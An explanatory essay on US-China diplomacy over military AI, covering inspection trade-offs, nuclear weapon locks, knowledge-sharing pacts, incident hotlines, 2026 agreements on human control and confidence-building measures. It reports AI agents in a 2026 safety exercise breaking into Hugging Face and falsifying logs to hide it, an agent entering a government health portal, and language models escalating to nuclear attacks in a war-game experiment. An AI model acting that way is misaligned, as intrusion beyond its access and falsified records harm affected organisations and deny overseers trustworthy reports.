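A rival can check some findings itself, so it does not have to trust the government that publishes them. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five widely available language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five tended to escalate, some suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks. Chinese researchers can repeat such a test on the same models without learning anything about American weapons. A government that published more such results would give its rival a reason for caution with little harm to its own military position.

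### When inspection reveals too much

The obvious way to settle doubts about a rival is to inspect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to arms control because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. In their view, fear of cheating cannot fully explain the rarity, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

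In their model, one state may arm in secret while another tries to detect it. (They find similar results when both can do both.) In each period, cheating costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than the punishment for being caught. Keeping to the deal brings a reward of up to *S*, paid for by what the two states save by not racing or fighting, and the cheat loses this reward if it succeeds or gets caught. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

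(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose *G* is 100, *S* is 20 and *k* is 1. If cheating has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 39 percent chance of detecting it, and if the chance of success is 20 percent, they need at least 94 percent. The faster a state could field a forbidden weapon, the more closely its rival must monitor it. This is a serious problem for military AI, because a single software update could change thousands of drones.

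Closer inspection also shows the inspecting state where a base is vulnerable and what else its rival owns. Beyond some level of inspection, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. If that level gave a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating, the two states could make a deal in the slower case but not in the faster one. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat.

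They find the trade-off in several historical negotiations. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which they could count by spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

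Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The problem is therefore common, but it may not have been the only obstacle to agreement in every case.

The trade-off is probably worse for AI than for missiles. Counting missiles reveals little about how to stop one in flight, but an inspector who can run a targeting program repeatedly can search for images that fool it. A further difficulty, described in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), is that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Inspectors of military AI might have to visit commercial laboratories, whose owners also have secrets to protect.

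A state could let observers watch a trial without giving them access to the software. That would reveal less than letting them examine it, but the observers would have to trust the state's claim that it had fielded the same version they saw.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Sharing safety techniques reveals less about a state's own forces and can reduce the danger from its rival's. The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working without a code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because the United States would be a likely victim of an unauthorised Soviet launch. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so the Soviet government would hear about it.

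In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that such transfers depend a lot on how complex the technology is. The early locks were simple enough for a rival to benefit just from hearing about them. Later ones were built into the weapon's design, and engineers could not explain them properly without working closely with the other side. That kind of help risks exposing both countries' secrets, so it requires trust between the people involved.

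American and Russian weapons scientists built such trust in the 1990s while working together to secure Russian nuclear material. China asked for help with locks in the same decade, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its nuclear weapons but did not provide American locks. Some Pakistani officials suspected that those locks would contain a hidden way to disable the weapons.

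Many AI safety techniques are easy to share, and companies and universities already publish a lot of them, but it is harder for a government to decide which ones it wants a rival to have. Governments will probably be more willing to share techniques that, like a lock, restrain the use of a weapon without making it more destructive. The closest equivalents to a lock in AI are ways to authenticate orders, record what a system did and switch it off. A method that stops a drone from mistaking a bus for a tank also protects civilians, but it makes the drone a better weapon. Even a real improvement in safety can tempt a state to take more risks.

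### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it for weapons. In the model, when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

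A simple example shows how a pact can fail because either the leader or the laggard refuses it. Suppose victory is worth 100. If the laggard races and wins, its hastily built system is equally likely to work or to cause a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 40. The leader has one discovery to offer, which is worth 9 to the laggard, and sharing it would lower the leader's payoff by 12.

| Laggard's chance of winning | Value of racing to the laggard | Cost of the laggard's race to the leader | Result |
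|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 6 | The leader will not share |
| 20% | 6 | 24 | Both prefer the pact |
| 40% | 12 | 48 | The laggard prefers to race |

A rival that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer it a deal, and a close rival wants more than the leader has to offer. A leader with smaller discoveries to share might still reach a deal with a close rival.

The leader could offer money instead, but the laggard would have reason to doubt the promise, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard had given up its work and fallen further behind. Shared discoveries keep the laggard strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, so the pact can hold without outside enforcement. *The IAEA Solution* also finds that the pact can work without perfect monitoring, which is encouraging given how hard AI is to inspect.

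It is less clear what the United States could offer China. Trump does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA. Chinese companies already learn a great deal by copying American models, so they might give up little to learn more. Advanced chips are harder to copy. The United States allows licensed sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, but Bessent says in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* that China has ordered few because it is trying to develop its own. Discoveries meant for other purposes might also help with the work the laggard had promised to stop, because AI is so general.

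### Accidents as they happen

Reporting accidents could prevent a war that neither side wants. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not an attack.

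Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent inside a power company's network and know from past cases that 30 percent of such intrusions are accidents. Suppose also that American officials would use a hotline to report 80 percent of accidents, but would also use it to pass off 20 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A call should raise the Chinese estimate of the probability that the intrusion was an accident from 30 to 63 percent.

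Silence should lower it to 10 percent, which creates a new danger. If the agents had falsified their logs, the American government might not know it had anything to report, and its silence would look like guilt. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 had a similar cause, in that American officials did not realise at first that AI had misled them.

A state that reports an accident also takes a risk. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the report helps everyone but may show attackers where a system is weak. It can also reveal the state's capabilities, as the R-16 explosion did to American analysts.

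Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before a hotline could work, both governments would have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. They would also need technical staff to run the channel. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call. A Chinese commentary, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, adds that the two sides would need to settle deadlines, what information each must provide and the consequences of failing to report.

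Even a good hotline would be too slow if two automated forces escalated within seconds. It is more useful after an intrusion that officials discover hours later, or when a drone strays across a border without provoking an immediate response.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow statement would not stop a leader from ordering a launch because of a false warning from AI.

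The next steps came through trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry confirmed that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two governments' first dialogue on AI under this arrangement in New York in September 2026. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line.

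The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, to mean AI in general, and the Chinese foreign ministry calls the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue". The two governments also agreed on a channel for incidents and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), promised faster work on military crisis communications.

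It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November Gilad Abiri still described it in Caixin as due that month. By 5 December, neither a meeting nor a postponement had been widely reported.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had gone further and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously.

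VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. It is also unclear which decisions the agreement covers. If people must take part in every decision, both countries might have to change air defences that fire automatically, but if the rule covers only major actions, it may change very little. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This is a serious gap because human control is one of the easiest parts of safety to fake. For now, either government could make this promise without intending to keep it, though a public breach might embarrass the presidents.

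Talks between the armed forces have been more regular. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because members of the Trump administration disagree about it.

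### The military AI summits

A wider group of countries has met since 2023 at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a non-binding document that countries can endorse.

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
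| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | No | No |

Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027. The United States also launched a declaration on military AI in 2023, which calls for testing these systems and training the people who use them. More than 50 countries have joined it, but China and Russia have not.

The two leading AI powers have thus moved away from the summits while talking more to each other. Their absence in 2026 means that the countries whose rivalry matters most have not endorsed the latest text. It does not prove that they reject the principles, since Bessent described a very similar one nine months later. An endorsement also would not show that a country tests its weapons any better, because nobody checks.

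### Are confidence-building measures worth having?

Dialogues, hotlines and notifications are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of international security, argues for them in War on the Rocks. She argues that arms control is unlikely for now because the great powers have little interest in it and do not know what they would be giving up in AI. Confidence-building measures require much less of them because they do not slow anyone's research or change who is ahead. Both governments also want to avoid an accidental war.

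Cold War experience is somewhat encouraging. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and American leaders used it to avoid misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea. In 1987 the governments set up centres for exchanging nuclear information, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. President Obama used this link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The CNAS paper of 2021 proposed an agreement for autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 naval agreement.

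Lonergan acknowledges that such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, the Vienna Document. Negotiations can also become an end in themselves. But she points out that other governments notice when a state stops a regular practice, which can be a useful warning.

Some critics think the rivals' aims are too far apart for arms control to work. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and so do not share the American interest in stability. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that even clever verification is useless until both sides want a deal. These objections are stronger against limits on weapons than against a hotline, because even a government that wants to change the world order has reason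 to avoid a war it did not plan.

More troublingly, a hotline could make states bolder. Some Chinese analysts have compared American proposals for crisis communication to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. They fear that the United States would send more ships and aircraft close to China if it were more confident that it could control an incident. Either military might likewise give its drones more autonomy if it expected to be able to resolve any mistake with a phone call.

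China has also refused to talk during disputes with the United States. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. An incident channel for AI would need people on both sides with orders to answer it even during such disputes.
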